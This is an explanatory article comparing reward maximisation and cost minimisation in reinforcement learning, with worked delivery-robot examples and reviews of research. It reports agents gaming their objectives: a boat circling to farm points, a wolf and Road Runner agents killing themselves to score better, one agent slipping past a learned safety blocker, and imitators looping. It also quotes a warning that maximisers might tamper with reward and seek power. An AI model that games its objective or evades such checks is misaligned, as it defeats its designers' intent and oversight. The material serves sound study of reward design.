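# Reward maximisation and cost minimisation as objectives in reinforcement learning safety

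## How reward and cost objectives are written

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to act. The designer scores the agent's behaviour with either rewards, whose total it should make large, or costs, whose total it should keep small.

Some researchers think cost minimisers are safer than reward maximisers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, holds that they are safer because cost cannot fall below zero. Warnings about advanced AI often describe systems that maximise something. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox quotes one such warning, that an advanced system with the objective of maximising its reward might tamper with the reward, remove humans who stand in the way, and seek power. Whether the warning also applies to a system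 that minimises something depends on what changes besides the word "maximising".

### A delivery robot as a decision process

For example, a delivery robot might move on a grid of cells, with the customer's door 15 moves from the starting cell and an open pit right beside that cell. The state is the cell the robot occupies, and an action is a move to a neighbouring cell. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. It may be a table (in this cell, go north) or may give each move a probability. An episode is one run, which ends when the robot reaches the door, falls into the pit or runs out of time.

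The floor may be slippery, so that a move north succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise lands the robot in the cell to one side. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities like these, and a reward or cost for each move. "Markov" means that the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery can run flat, the cell alone is not enough, because the same cell leads to different futures with a full battery and an empty one, so the designer has to include the battery charge in the state.

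Suppose now that the designer pays 100 for reaching the door, deducts 100 for falling into the pit, and deducts 1 for every other move. The total reward of a run is its return. Most work in the field counts later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Writing rₜ for the reward at step t, and counting steps from zero, the return is

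G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

With γ at 0.95 and no slipping, the robot loses about 10.2 in deductions over the first fourteen moves of the direct route to the door. The reward of 100 on the fifteenth move is discounted to about 48.8, so the return is roughly 38.5. Stepping into the pit returns −100. On a slippery floor, the same policy will produce different returns on different runs, so the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return weighted by probability.

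### Why reversing the sign changes nothing

Let the designer rewrite the problem in costs by setting c = −r at every step. An ordinary move now costs 1, the pit costs 100 and the door costs −100. The direct route has a total discounted cost of about −38.5 and the pit a total of 100. A robot that minimises cost takes the direct route, as the maximiser did. The arithmetic behind this is one line long:

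Σ γᵗcₜ = Σ γᵗ(−rₜ) = −Σ γᵗrₜ

The equation holds for every run, so it also holds for the average over runs. If one policy has a higher expected return than another, it has a lower expected cost by the same margin. The two descriptions therefore rank policies in the same order, and nobody watching the robot could tell which one the designer had used. If the quoted warning about reward maximisers is right, it applies equally to a system that minimises the negative of the same reward.

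The methods of solution carry over as well. Define the value v(s) of a state as the best expected return available from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(s) = maxₐ E[r + γv(s′)]

where E stands for the expected value, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the available actions a. In words, the value of a state is what the best action brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The cost version is

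J(s) = minₐ E[c + γJ(s′)]

and J(s) equals −v(s) in every state. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, makes the same substitution: for a maximisation problem he writes the algorithm with "max" in place of "min", and the "cost-to-go" becomes the "value". Much the same goes for training by gradients. A step uphill on the return and a step downhill on its negative change the agent's parameters by identical amounts.

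Many tasks that researchers write as rewards are already minimisation problems. In one of Knox's examples, an agent on a grid receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. Its return is the negative of the time it takes to reach the goal, and Knox describes the task as minimising the mean of that time.

The door in the robot's translated costs has a cost of −100, but people often think of costs as never negative. A designer might therefore add 100 to every cost, so that the door costs 0, a move costs 101 and the pit costs 200. The identity above covers the change of sign but not this addition. Knox states that adding a constant to every reward is sure to preserve the set of best policies when, from each state, all possible runs have the same length. Typical tasks with a goal or a failure state do not meet this condition. The robot's task doesn't meet it either, since the pit ends a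 run after one move and the door after fifteen.

### Two habits of notation

The habit of writing costs comes from control engineering and from much of operations research, where the quantity of interest tends to be error, effort, time or money. One of Bertsekas's examples is a material that passes through a row of ovens. The controller chooses the heat uₖ in each oven and wants the final temperature x to end up near a target T without using much energy, so it minimises

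r(x − T)² + Σ uₖ²

Here r is a positive weight on missing the target (not a reward). Both terms are squares, so neither can be negative, and it would be odd to write the problem any other way. Another of his examples is a machine that must carry out four operations, with a setup cost for moving from each to the next and some restrictions on the order. The cheapest permitted order costs 10. The cost acts as a distance, and the controller looks for the shortest path.

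*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* distinguishes control problems in which a system should follow a reference level or trajectory from those in which the controller has to "extremize" some measure of the system's behaviour, meaning maximise or minimise it.

Reward came into the subject from the study of animals. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, as stated in 1911, held that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* traces two parallel lines of work from there. Psychologists built models of conditioning such as the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which learns from the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. Applied mathematicians developed algorithms based on Richard Bellman's MDPs of 1957. The field's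 name reflects its roots in animal research. LaValle's *Terminology* explains that a good choice in a model with rewards looks like positive reinforcement, and suggests that the field might have been called "cost-based learning" if its models had used costs.

Harry Klopf, whose ideas helped to start modern reinforcement learning in the late 1970s, thought that maximising was the key to intelligence. He held that a system which tries to maximise something differs in kind from one that seeks an equilibrium, as a thermostat does. He was not contrasting maximising with minimising.

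Bertsekas gives a long list of equivalent terms for readers who cross from one field to the other. These are the entries that matter most here, with the usual symbols:

| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| Agent | Decision maker or controller |
| Environment | System |
| State s | State x |
| Action a | Control u |
| Reward r of a step | Opposite of the cost g of a stage |
| Value function | Opposite of the cost function J |
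| Maximising the value function | Minimising the cost function |
| Discount factor γ | Discount factor α |

The division between reward and cost notation is not clean. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, points out that the MDP notation going back to Bellman has a one-period reward r(s, a), so the mathematics of planning never used costs exclusively. The draft textbook *modern adaptive control and reinforcement learning* uses costs and gives the joking reason "Because we are pessimistic academics, we will deal in costs". Fields with different vocabularies still agree on a good deal. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, proposes a single model of the decision maker that he considers widely held across psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience.

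The word "cost" causes confusion because, in work on safe reinforcement learning, it usually means a further quantity that the agent has to track alongside the reward, and it need not equal the negative reward, −r. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses r for reward from the start and introduces costs and constraints only in later chapters.

### Four differences behind one pair of words

Arguments about maximisers and minimisers may concern any of four differences: the sign of the objective, the limits on its total, whether there is a constraint, and when the objective is applied.

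Of the four, only the sign makes no difference by definition, and this holds only if the cost equals −r at every step and the conditions for ending an episode, the discounting and the learning method stay the same. In practice, a designer who moves from rewards to costs often changes one of these as well, and any difference in behaviour then comes from that change.

Either a reward or a cost can have a limit on its total. If a cost can never be negative, no run can have a total below zero, but a bad run's total can be arbitrarily large. A reward that can never be positive likewise limits how good a run can be, but not how bad. The delivery robot's return can never exceed 100, because it receives the reward at the door only once and the run then ends. If it instead received 1 for each parcel, with no end to its shift and no discounting, its return would have no ceiling. Costs can also lack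 a floor. A building controller that minimises the electricity bill can push the bill below zero if it can sell power back to the grid. Testing a safety argument that relies on a floor therefore requires checking whether the limit is on how good or how bad the total can be.

A designer who wants many deliveries but few bumps against pedestrians can write the problem in two ways. The first is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each bump, which leaves a single number to maximise. The second is to keep a reward r for deliveries and a separate cost c for bumps, and to seek the largest expected total of r among policies whose expected total of c stays within a limit d. Researchers call this second version a constrained MDP. Here c is not −r, and rewriting the objective as "minimise −r" would not change the limit on bumps.

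The last difference is when the system uses the objective. Some controllers use it every time they choose an action. In a scheme Bertsekas describes, the controller adds the immediate cost of each available action to an estimate of all later costs, and takes the action with the smallest sum. If the designer raises the cost of the pit, the controller's next action may change. With a neural network policy, the reward is used only during training, to adjust the network's parameters so that actions that led to high returns become more probable. Deleting the reward function after training would not change how the robot drives.

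### Training on a reward and pursuing it

A policy trained on a reward need not itself pursue that reward. The best-known statement of this point is Turner's (2022) *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He then imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot may later come to understand that the button produces reward, but Turner sees no reason to expect it to pursue the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to do so.

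Turner argues that selecting for agents that collect a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if the goal in training is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it.

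Turner limits the claim in several ways. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. He expects capable agents to care about reward to some degree, but not as their main motive. He also grants that some designs explicitly maximise reward, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. The first commenter under the essay agreed that learned policies probably do not purely optimise anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures Turner had in mind, because deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward.

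The essay reports no experiments. Its mechanism and analogy are enough to show that training a system on reward does not necessarily make it pursue reward, but they are much weaker support for the forecast that reward-seeking will be a minor motive in capable systems.

A delivery robot trained on a cost with a floor at zero may have learned to seek out doors, parcels, or something else that was correlated with low cost during training. The floor limits the training signal, but it does not necessarily limit what the robot pursues.

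## How the sign of the objective affects when a task ends and what is learned

Reversing the sign of every reward leaves behaviour as it was, but adding a constant to every step may not. If the constant is k and a run lasts T steps, the total changes by

k + γk + … + γᵀ⁻¹k = k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by kT without discounting. If no run ever ends, each gains k/(1 − γ) and the constant does no harm. It can change which policy is best when the agent's own actions affect T. With γ at 0.95 and k at 1, a run of one move gains 1, a run of fifteen moves gains about 10.7, and an endless run gains 20.

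### The robot and the pit

In a simpler version of the delivery robot example, the floor is dry, there is no discounting, and every move costs 1. Falling into the pit costs a further 10 and ends the run, while reaching the door ends it with no further cost or reward. The pit is one move away and the door is fifteen, so a robot that minimises cost steps into the pit for a total of 11 rather than going to the door for a total of 15.

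Suppose the designer sees this and adds 2 to the reward for every move, so that an ordinary move earns 1. A delivery now earns 15 and entering the pit loses 9. But the robot can earn 100 by wandering until a time limit of 100 moves, so it never delivers the parcel. The table gives the total reward for each course of action, and shows the totals with a smaller added constant for comparison.

| Added to each move | Pit (1 move) | Door (15 moves) | Wandering (100 moves) | Best choice |
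|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | −15 | −100 | Pit |
| 0.5 | −10.5 | −7.5 | −50 | Door |
| 2 | −9 | 15 | 100 | Wandering |

The robot makes the delivery only if the constant lies between 2/7 and 1. The designer could instead keep the cost of each move the same and raise the cost of the pit above 14. Discounting also shifts these thresholds. At γ = 0.95, the fifteen moves to the door cost about 10.7, slightly less than the pit's 11, so the robot delivers the parcel without an added constant.

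Zero matters because it is the agent's reward after the run ends. Researchers make this explicit by having a finished run enter an absorbing state, where every action leads back to the same state and gives no reward. If the designer had also given a reward of 2 per move in the absorbing state, up to the hundredth move, all three totals would have risen by 200 and the robot would still have chosen the pit.

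Knox describes two rewards for a grid task that differ by exactly 1 at every step. The first gives 1 for a move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. An agent can step back and forth indefinitely and collect 1 on every second move, and Knox asks whether it would ever finish. The second gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other, so stepping back loses a point and the agent heads for the goal. Knox classes both as misaligned with the designer's purpose, which was to minimise the average time to the goal. The second reward works, but it depends on the designer having correctly judged which moves lead to the goal.

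An agent that loses points at every step does better to finish early, by whichever ending has the smallest penalty, while one that gains points at every step does better to keep going. Large scores for particular endings can outweigh either tendency. In a driving reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018, and that Knox reproduces, a car at an intersection loses 0.01 per step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for arriving. A collision would improve the car's total only if it avoided more than 1,000 steps of waiting, whereas the robot's fall has to avoid only a little over 10 moves.

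### Agents that die on purpose

The ChinAI newsletter's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a computer game that went viral on the Chinese internet because of this effect. In the game, a wolf hunts sheep. It gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. Over 20,000 training iterations, the wolf got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into a rock, because this lost fewer points than chasing sheep and failing to catch any.

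A crash loses 1 point, the same as ten seconds of delay. If 30 seconds remain and a chase would use them all, the chase loses 3 points for time and gains, on average, 10 points multiplied by the chance of a catch. Chasing therefore scores better than crashing into the rock only if that chance is above one in five. A skilled wolf should easily catch sheep more often than that, but a clumsy one may well not. One of the designers attributed the problem to too little training, and with more iterations the wolf did learn to catch sheep.

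The wolf's case is therefore less serious than the robot's. Hunting was the best policy for a wolf able to hunt, and the suicides were a stage in its learning, whereas more training would only reinforce the robot's choice of the pit. That stage can still last a long time, because a wolf that dies within seconds gets little practice at hunting. ChinAI relies on a press article and a designer's video and gives no success rates, so the story illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

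Agents can also learn to die when there is no time penalty to escape. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) uses the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird scores points by eating seed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. Researchers already knew that agents in this game learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment on Level 1. They then repeat part of the level, where they earn more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Because these agents can keep scoring after losing a life, dying lets them collect more positive reward on Level 1.

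Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched the agent for the first four and a half hours and blocked every fatal move, and a neural network trained on the person's decisions then took over. An early version of the network stopped the usual trick. But after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, which the network apparently did not recognise as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, the rate fell from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for the unsupervised agent. Writing the game's points as negative costs would not have changed the incentive to die.

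### Survival bias in imitation learning

In the cases so far, a designer chose the numbers by hand, but the same problem arises when a program learns the reward from examples. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's. The agent's reward for a move depends on D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the move is the expert's. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise as the move looks more like the expert's.

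Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that it can decide whether the agent finishes the task. They consider a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent might instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The step back earns close to nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the detour lets the agent collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. Writing r₁₂ for that reward and r₂g for the reward of the final step, the expert's route has the higher return only if

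r₁₂ < r₂g(1 − γ²)/γ

With γ at 0.99, the expert's route returns more than the loop only if the first reward is less than about a fiftieth of the second. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the looping agent's moves and half of the expert's, so the best discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The final step makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, which gives D = 2/3. The rewards, with logarithms to base 10, are then about 0.30 and 0.48, so the first is far too large to meet the condition. The loop returns about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77, so an agent trained to imitate the expert would get a higher return by looping.

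A positive reward at every step can also make a bad imitator look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, using an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every move. Each step until the episode ended therefore earned the same positive reward, whatever the robot did. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly.

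The same formula did harm on tasks where speed matters. People in virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot arm to one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or pushed one block up against another. Given 600 of these demonstrations and the positive reward, the agent failed completely to reproduce the behaviour. The negative formula has the opposite fault, because it penalises every step and leads to collapse in tasks that depend on survival. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign but tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from the expert. Agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

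The repair that Kostrikov and colleagues propose goes back to the absorbing state. The usual methods give it a reward of zero without anyone having chosen that number. They add a marker to the state that records whether the run is over, and let the discriminator learn a reward for being finished as well. For a run that ends at step T, the return from the last step becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(sₐ) + γ²r(sₐ) + …

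where sₐ is the absorbing state. If the expert's runs end at a goal, the discriminator can learn that finishing is what the expert does and reward it. If the expert never falls over, it can learn to score a fall badly. With this change, and an algorithm that reuses old experience, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies the same bias. It finds that an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other can also reward looping, and it proposes a neutral reward function as a remedy. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that learning a reward for the absorbing state has practical drawbacks, because it turns a task that ends into one that does not and needs extra software to add the new states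 to each environment.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starting estimates

Adding a constant to every reward can affect learning even where it leaves the best policy unchanged. Many agents keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that will follow each action in each state. These estimates usually start at or near zero. If every step gives a negative reward, all the true returns are negative, so an action the agent has never tried looks better than any it has tried. If every step gives a positive reward, an untried action looks worse than one that has already brought a reward.

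Suppose the robot's first cell has four possible moves, one of them into the pit, and the robot always takes the move with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. If each move costs 1, the estimate for any move it tries drops below zero, so it picks an untried move on its next visit. It steps into the pit by its fourth choice in that cell at the latest. If each move earns 1, the estimate for the first safe move it tries rises above zero, and the robot repeats that move from then on. It steps into the pit only if its first choice leads there, a one in four chance, but it may never find the door.

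Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, calculated the size of this effect. Adding b to every reward in a task that never ends raises every true Q-value by b/(1 − γ). A network that starts at zero on the shifted task therefore has the same initial error as one that starts at −b/(1 − γ) on the original task. With γ at 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from each reward is equivalent to starting every estimate at +50, and adding 0.5 is equivalent to starting at −50.

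The researchers first tested a negative reward shift in a maze that gave a reward of 1 at the far corner and 0 elsewhere. The shift made learning much faster and outperformed a method that gives the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They then used five harder exploration tasks, including Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward improved a standard Q-learning network. A popular curiosity bonus, which is always positive, made the same network worse and helped only when the researchers shifted it below zero. An agent must visit a new state before it can receive a curiosity bonus, whereas the optimistic estimates produced by a negative shift make the state attractive before the first visit.

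In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot test its guesses about actions that the data doesn't cover, so pessimism about those actions protects it from its own errors. Sun and colleagues found that adding a positive constant to the reward improved two established offline methods, while adding a negative one hindered them. They also trained three networks, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, on simulated walking robots that could gather new experience, and picked one network at random for each policy update. This combination beat the standard algorithm in all five environments.

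Their argument that the best policy stays the same assumes that the shift b is added at every step forever, for a total of b/(1 − γ), but several of their tasks can end. This matters little in the maze, because the only ending apart from a time limit is the goal, and a penalty for each step gives the agent another reason to reach it quickly. The effect is less clear in Hopper, where a fall usually ends the run. A positive shift there also rewards the robot for staying upright, and some of the offline gain could come from that instead of from pessimism. They also acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

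The experiments measured scores, not accidents, so the link from exploration to danger rests on arguments like the one about the robot's four moves. Saunders and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar. An objective made entirely of costs pushes such an agent towards actions it has not tried. A designer who chose costs for safety could therefore get more accidents during training, unless something other than the objective kept the agent away from the worst actions.

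One bad experience may not be enough to teach an agent to avoid something permanently. In the video game Pong, Saunders and colleagues made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone and set a penalty for entering it that was larger than any score the agent could achieve. Even after mastering the game, the agent still tried to enter the zone about once every hundred episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. They concluded that the agent was forgetting how bad the zone was and had to enter it again to relearn this.

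### Training a language model on penalties alone

When a language model answers a mathematics question and a grader scores the finished answer once, the length of the answer is not part of the score. Scoring right answers 0 and wrong answers −1 is the same as scoring them 1 and 0 and then subtracting 1 from every score, so training on penalties alone ranks policies the same way as training on rewards alone. This would change if the grader penalised every word, because the model could then reduce its total penalty by writing shorter answers.

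The model nevertheless learns from different answers under the two schemes. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each sampled answer changes the model in proportion to its score, so an answer that scores 0 changes nothing. The model therefore learns only from its wrong answers when those are penalised, and only from its correct answers when those are rewarded.

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, a common mistake 0.5 and a rarer mistake 0.2. Training adjusts a score for each answer, and a higher score makes that answer more likely. If the model makes the common mistake, the penalty lowers that mistake's score by 0.5 and raises the right answer's by 0.3 and the rarer mistake's by 0.2, so the more likely alternative gains more. If the model gives the right answer, the reward raises its score by 0.7 and lowers the common mistake's by 0.5 and the rarer mistake's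 by 0.2. All these changes are multiplied by the learning rate.

Averaged over every answer the model might give, both schemes raise the right answer's number by 0.21. A real batch holds only a few answers to each question, so the schemes' effects can differ. If the model never gets a hard question right, it learns nothing from rewards alone. Penalties make the mistakes it has made less likely, much as costs push the robot towards untried moves, but the probability may shift to some other mistake. When a question has several correct solutions, rewards favour those the model happened to produce, while penalties leave the solutions' relative probabilities largely unchanged.

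A trainer can remove the difference by subtracting the batch's average score from each answer's score. If one answer in four is right, right answers then score 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25 under either scheme.

### Subtracting the average reward

A similar subtraction works for tasks that never end. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, illustrate the need for it with a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 on one of its three steps, an average of 1 per step. With γ at 0.8, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ at 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best state and the worst is about 2 in both cases, and only such gaps matter for choosing actions. The rest of each value is an offset equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, and a learner has to estimate it separately for every state before it can detect small differences.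 Adding a constant c to the rewards changes the offset by c/(1 − γ).

Reward centering keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each new reward. In the three-state loop, this brings the values at γ = 0.99 down to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Naik and colleagues tested the method on a row of seven states with an average reward of 0.25, over 50 runs of 50,000 steps. Without centering, the error in the value estimates started at around 2.5 for γ = 0.9 and around 25 for γ = 0.99. With centering, the error fell much faster but settled slightly higher because the estimate of the average reward kept changing.

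The simple running average fails when the agent learns about one policy while following another, because it then measures the wrong policy's rewards. In one such test it settled at about 0.5 instead of 0.25. The remedy is to update the average using the error in the agent's value predictions. Adding a constant to all the rewards of a problem made standard methods do much worse but did not affect centred methods. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later applied the refined version to simulated robots and Atari games, and reported an average gain in the rate of reward on the robots.

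In an endless task, a learner that uses reward centring soon behaves the same way whether the designer gave the steps negative or positive rewards. Centring is not safe to carry over to tasks that end, because subtracting the average there adds another constant to the reward for every step. The robot that received a reward of 1 for each move while wandering has an average reward of 1, so centring would make each move worth 0 and leave the robot no reason to prefer delivering the parcel to wandering until the time limit.

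## Endless tasks and totals without a limit

The robot that earned 1 for every move collected only 100 by wandering, because a time limit stopped it after 100 moves. Without the limit, its total would diverge, meaning it would eventually pass any number. If a robot loses 1 for every move and never stops, its total diverges towards negative infinity. If rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total keeps switching between 1 and 0 and never settles on a value.

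Infinite totals are a poor basis for choosing between policies. A robot that delivers a parcel every ten moves and one that delivers a parcel every five both collect infinite reward, though the second does twice as much work. Similarly, two robots that waste power at different rates both accumulate infinite cost. When only some policies have infinite totals, the choice depends on whether the agent maximises reward or minimises cost. An agent that can collect infinite reward by continuing for ever prefers this to any finite reward for finishing, whereas an agent that incurs cost until it finishes prefers any finite total cost to an infinite one.

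### How discounting limits the total

Most reinforcement learning avoids infinite totals by discounting. If no single reward is larger in size than R_max, and γ is below 1, then

|G| ≤ R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, the return always stays between −100 and 100 times the size of the largest single reward or cost. The objective is therefore bounded above and below, whether the designer writes it in rewards or costs.

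In an endless task where the reward r never exceeds R_max, the designer can replace the reward with a cost c = R_max − r at every step. This cost is never negative, and its discounted total is R_max/(1 − γ) − G, so the policy with the lowest total cost is the one with the highest return G. An ordinary discounted reward maximiser is therefore equivalent to a minimiser whose cost cannot fall below zero. If the task can end, the equivalence requires the cost to continue in the absorbing state.

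Feinberg points out in *Total Reward Criteria* that discounting is equivalent to a random time limit. The expected total is the same if later rewards keep their full value but the task has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. At γ = 0.99, the task lasts 100 steps on average.

A bound on the total does not stop an agent from repeating the same moves for reward instead of finishing its task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that collects a reward of 1 on every second move forever has a discounted return of about 50, so it will keep doing this rather than finish for a reward of 40.

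### Loops that collect reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known loop of this kind. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progress round it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Even a loop that eventually ended would have been the better choice if it yielded more points than the course.

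The same problem had come up in 1998 in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their simulated rider had to balance a bicycle and steer it to a particular place. It would have taken a very long time to reach the goal by chance, so the researchers gave it small rewards for heading towards the goal. They did not at first penalise it for heading away, and it learned to ride in circles. If the reward were 1 for each metre closer to the goal, a circle 40 metres across would earn about 40 on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lose nothing on the other half.

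Researchers call adding such intermediate rewards "shaping". According to DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, the points for hitting targets in the boat race were a shaping reward meant to help the agent get around the course, but they changed which policy was best.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot create these loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

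F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In an endless run with bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The extra rewards therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount. The same is true of tasks that end if the final absorbing state has a potential of zero.

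For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the shaping reward is then +1 for each metre closer to the goal and −1 for each metre further away, so riding a full circle adds up to zero.

With discounting, the cancellation is less obvious because the robot can receive extra reward for standing still. Suppose the delivery robot is 15 moves from the door, its potential is minus its distance from the door, and γ is 0.95. If it stands still, it receives an extra 15 − 0.95 × 15 = 0.75 at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted total of these rewards is 15, the same as on the direct route to the door. The choice between standing still and delivering therefore still depends on the original reward.

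Ng and colleagues also showed that, unless the designer knows something more about the task, any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplying them all by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look optimal. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing every change of reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

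Potential-based shaping does not change the original objective, so it cannot fix one that is wrong. If the boat's designers had kept the game's score as the main reward and added a potential for progress round the course, circling in the lagoon would still have had a higher return than finishing the race.

### Making every loop cost something

A different remedy is to minimise costs. In a shortest-path problem, the agent must reach a destination at the lowest total cost, with no discounting. If every step has a positive cost, going round in a circle only increases the total, and a run that never arrives has an infinite cost.

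In 1991, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, worked out how much of this depends on every single cost being positive. Earlier work by Eaton and Zadeh, on intercepting a randomly moving target in the least expected time, had assumed a positive cost at every step. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy "proper" if it reaches the destination with probability one from every state. They assume, for a finite number of states, that

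- at least one proper policy exists, and
- every fixed policy that is not proper has an infinite cost from at least one state.

The analysis also needs a technical condition, which holds whenever each state offers a finite number of actions. Under these assumptions, some proper policy is optimal, and the Bellman equation has a single solution. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the equation to a set of estimates, converges to this solution whatever the initial estimates.

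Individual steps may have negative costs under these assumptions. When each move has only one possible outcome, the second assumption requires every loop to have a positive total cost. Suppose a lap of the boat's lagoon takes 20 steps and hits three targets worth 1 point each. A penalty of between 0.15 and 1 point per step would make each lap a net loss, even though the steps that hit targets would still bring a gain. A designer could subtract the same penalty from rewards, so the remedy does not depend on calling the objective a cost. The penalty also does not ensure that the run ends in the right place, as the robot's choice of the pit showed.

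The results no longer hold when a loop has zero cost. In an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent can leave for the destination at a cost of −1 (a reward of 1) or move back and forth between two states at no cost. The optimal cost is −1 from either state, but the Bellman equation is also satisfied if both states have a cost of −5, −1,000 or any other number below −1. Each state's estimate is supported only by the other's, and because moving between them costs nothing, no experience contradicts it. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows that with loops of zero or negative cost, standard algorithms may not converge to the optimal cost, and a policy that never reaches the destination may be optimal.

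### Stop for 1, or wait for 0

The same difficulty appears with a single state. At each step, an agent may stop and receive 1, or wait and receive 0. There is no discounting. The best possible return is plainly 1, and the optimality equation (another name for the Bellman equation) reads

v = max(1, 0 + v)

With v = 1, stopping and waiting both attain the maximum. An agent that always takes an action with the highest value may choose to wait, which leaves it in the same position. It can repeat this forever and earn nothing, even though each choice was among the best according to the correct values. If it starts with an estimate of 5 for waiting, the equation gives max(1, 5) = 5, so it prefers waiting and never learns that the estimate is wrong.

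Discounting removes the tie. With γ = 0.99, waiting for one step and then stopping is worth 0.99, so the agent stops.

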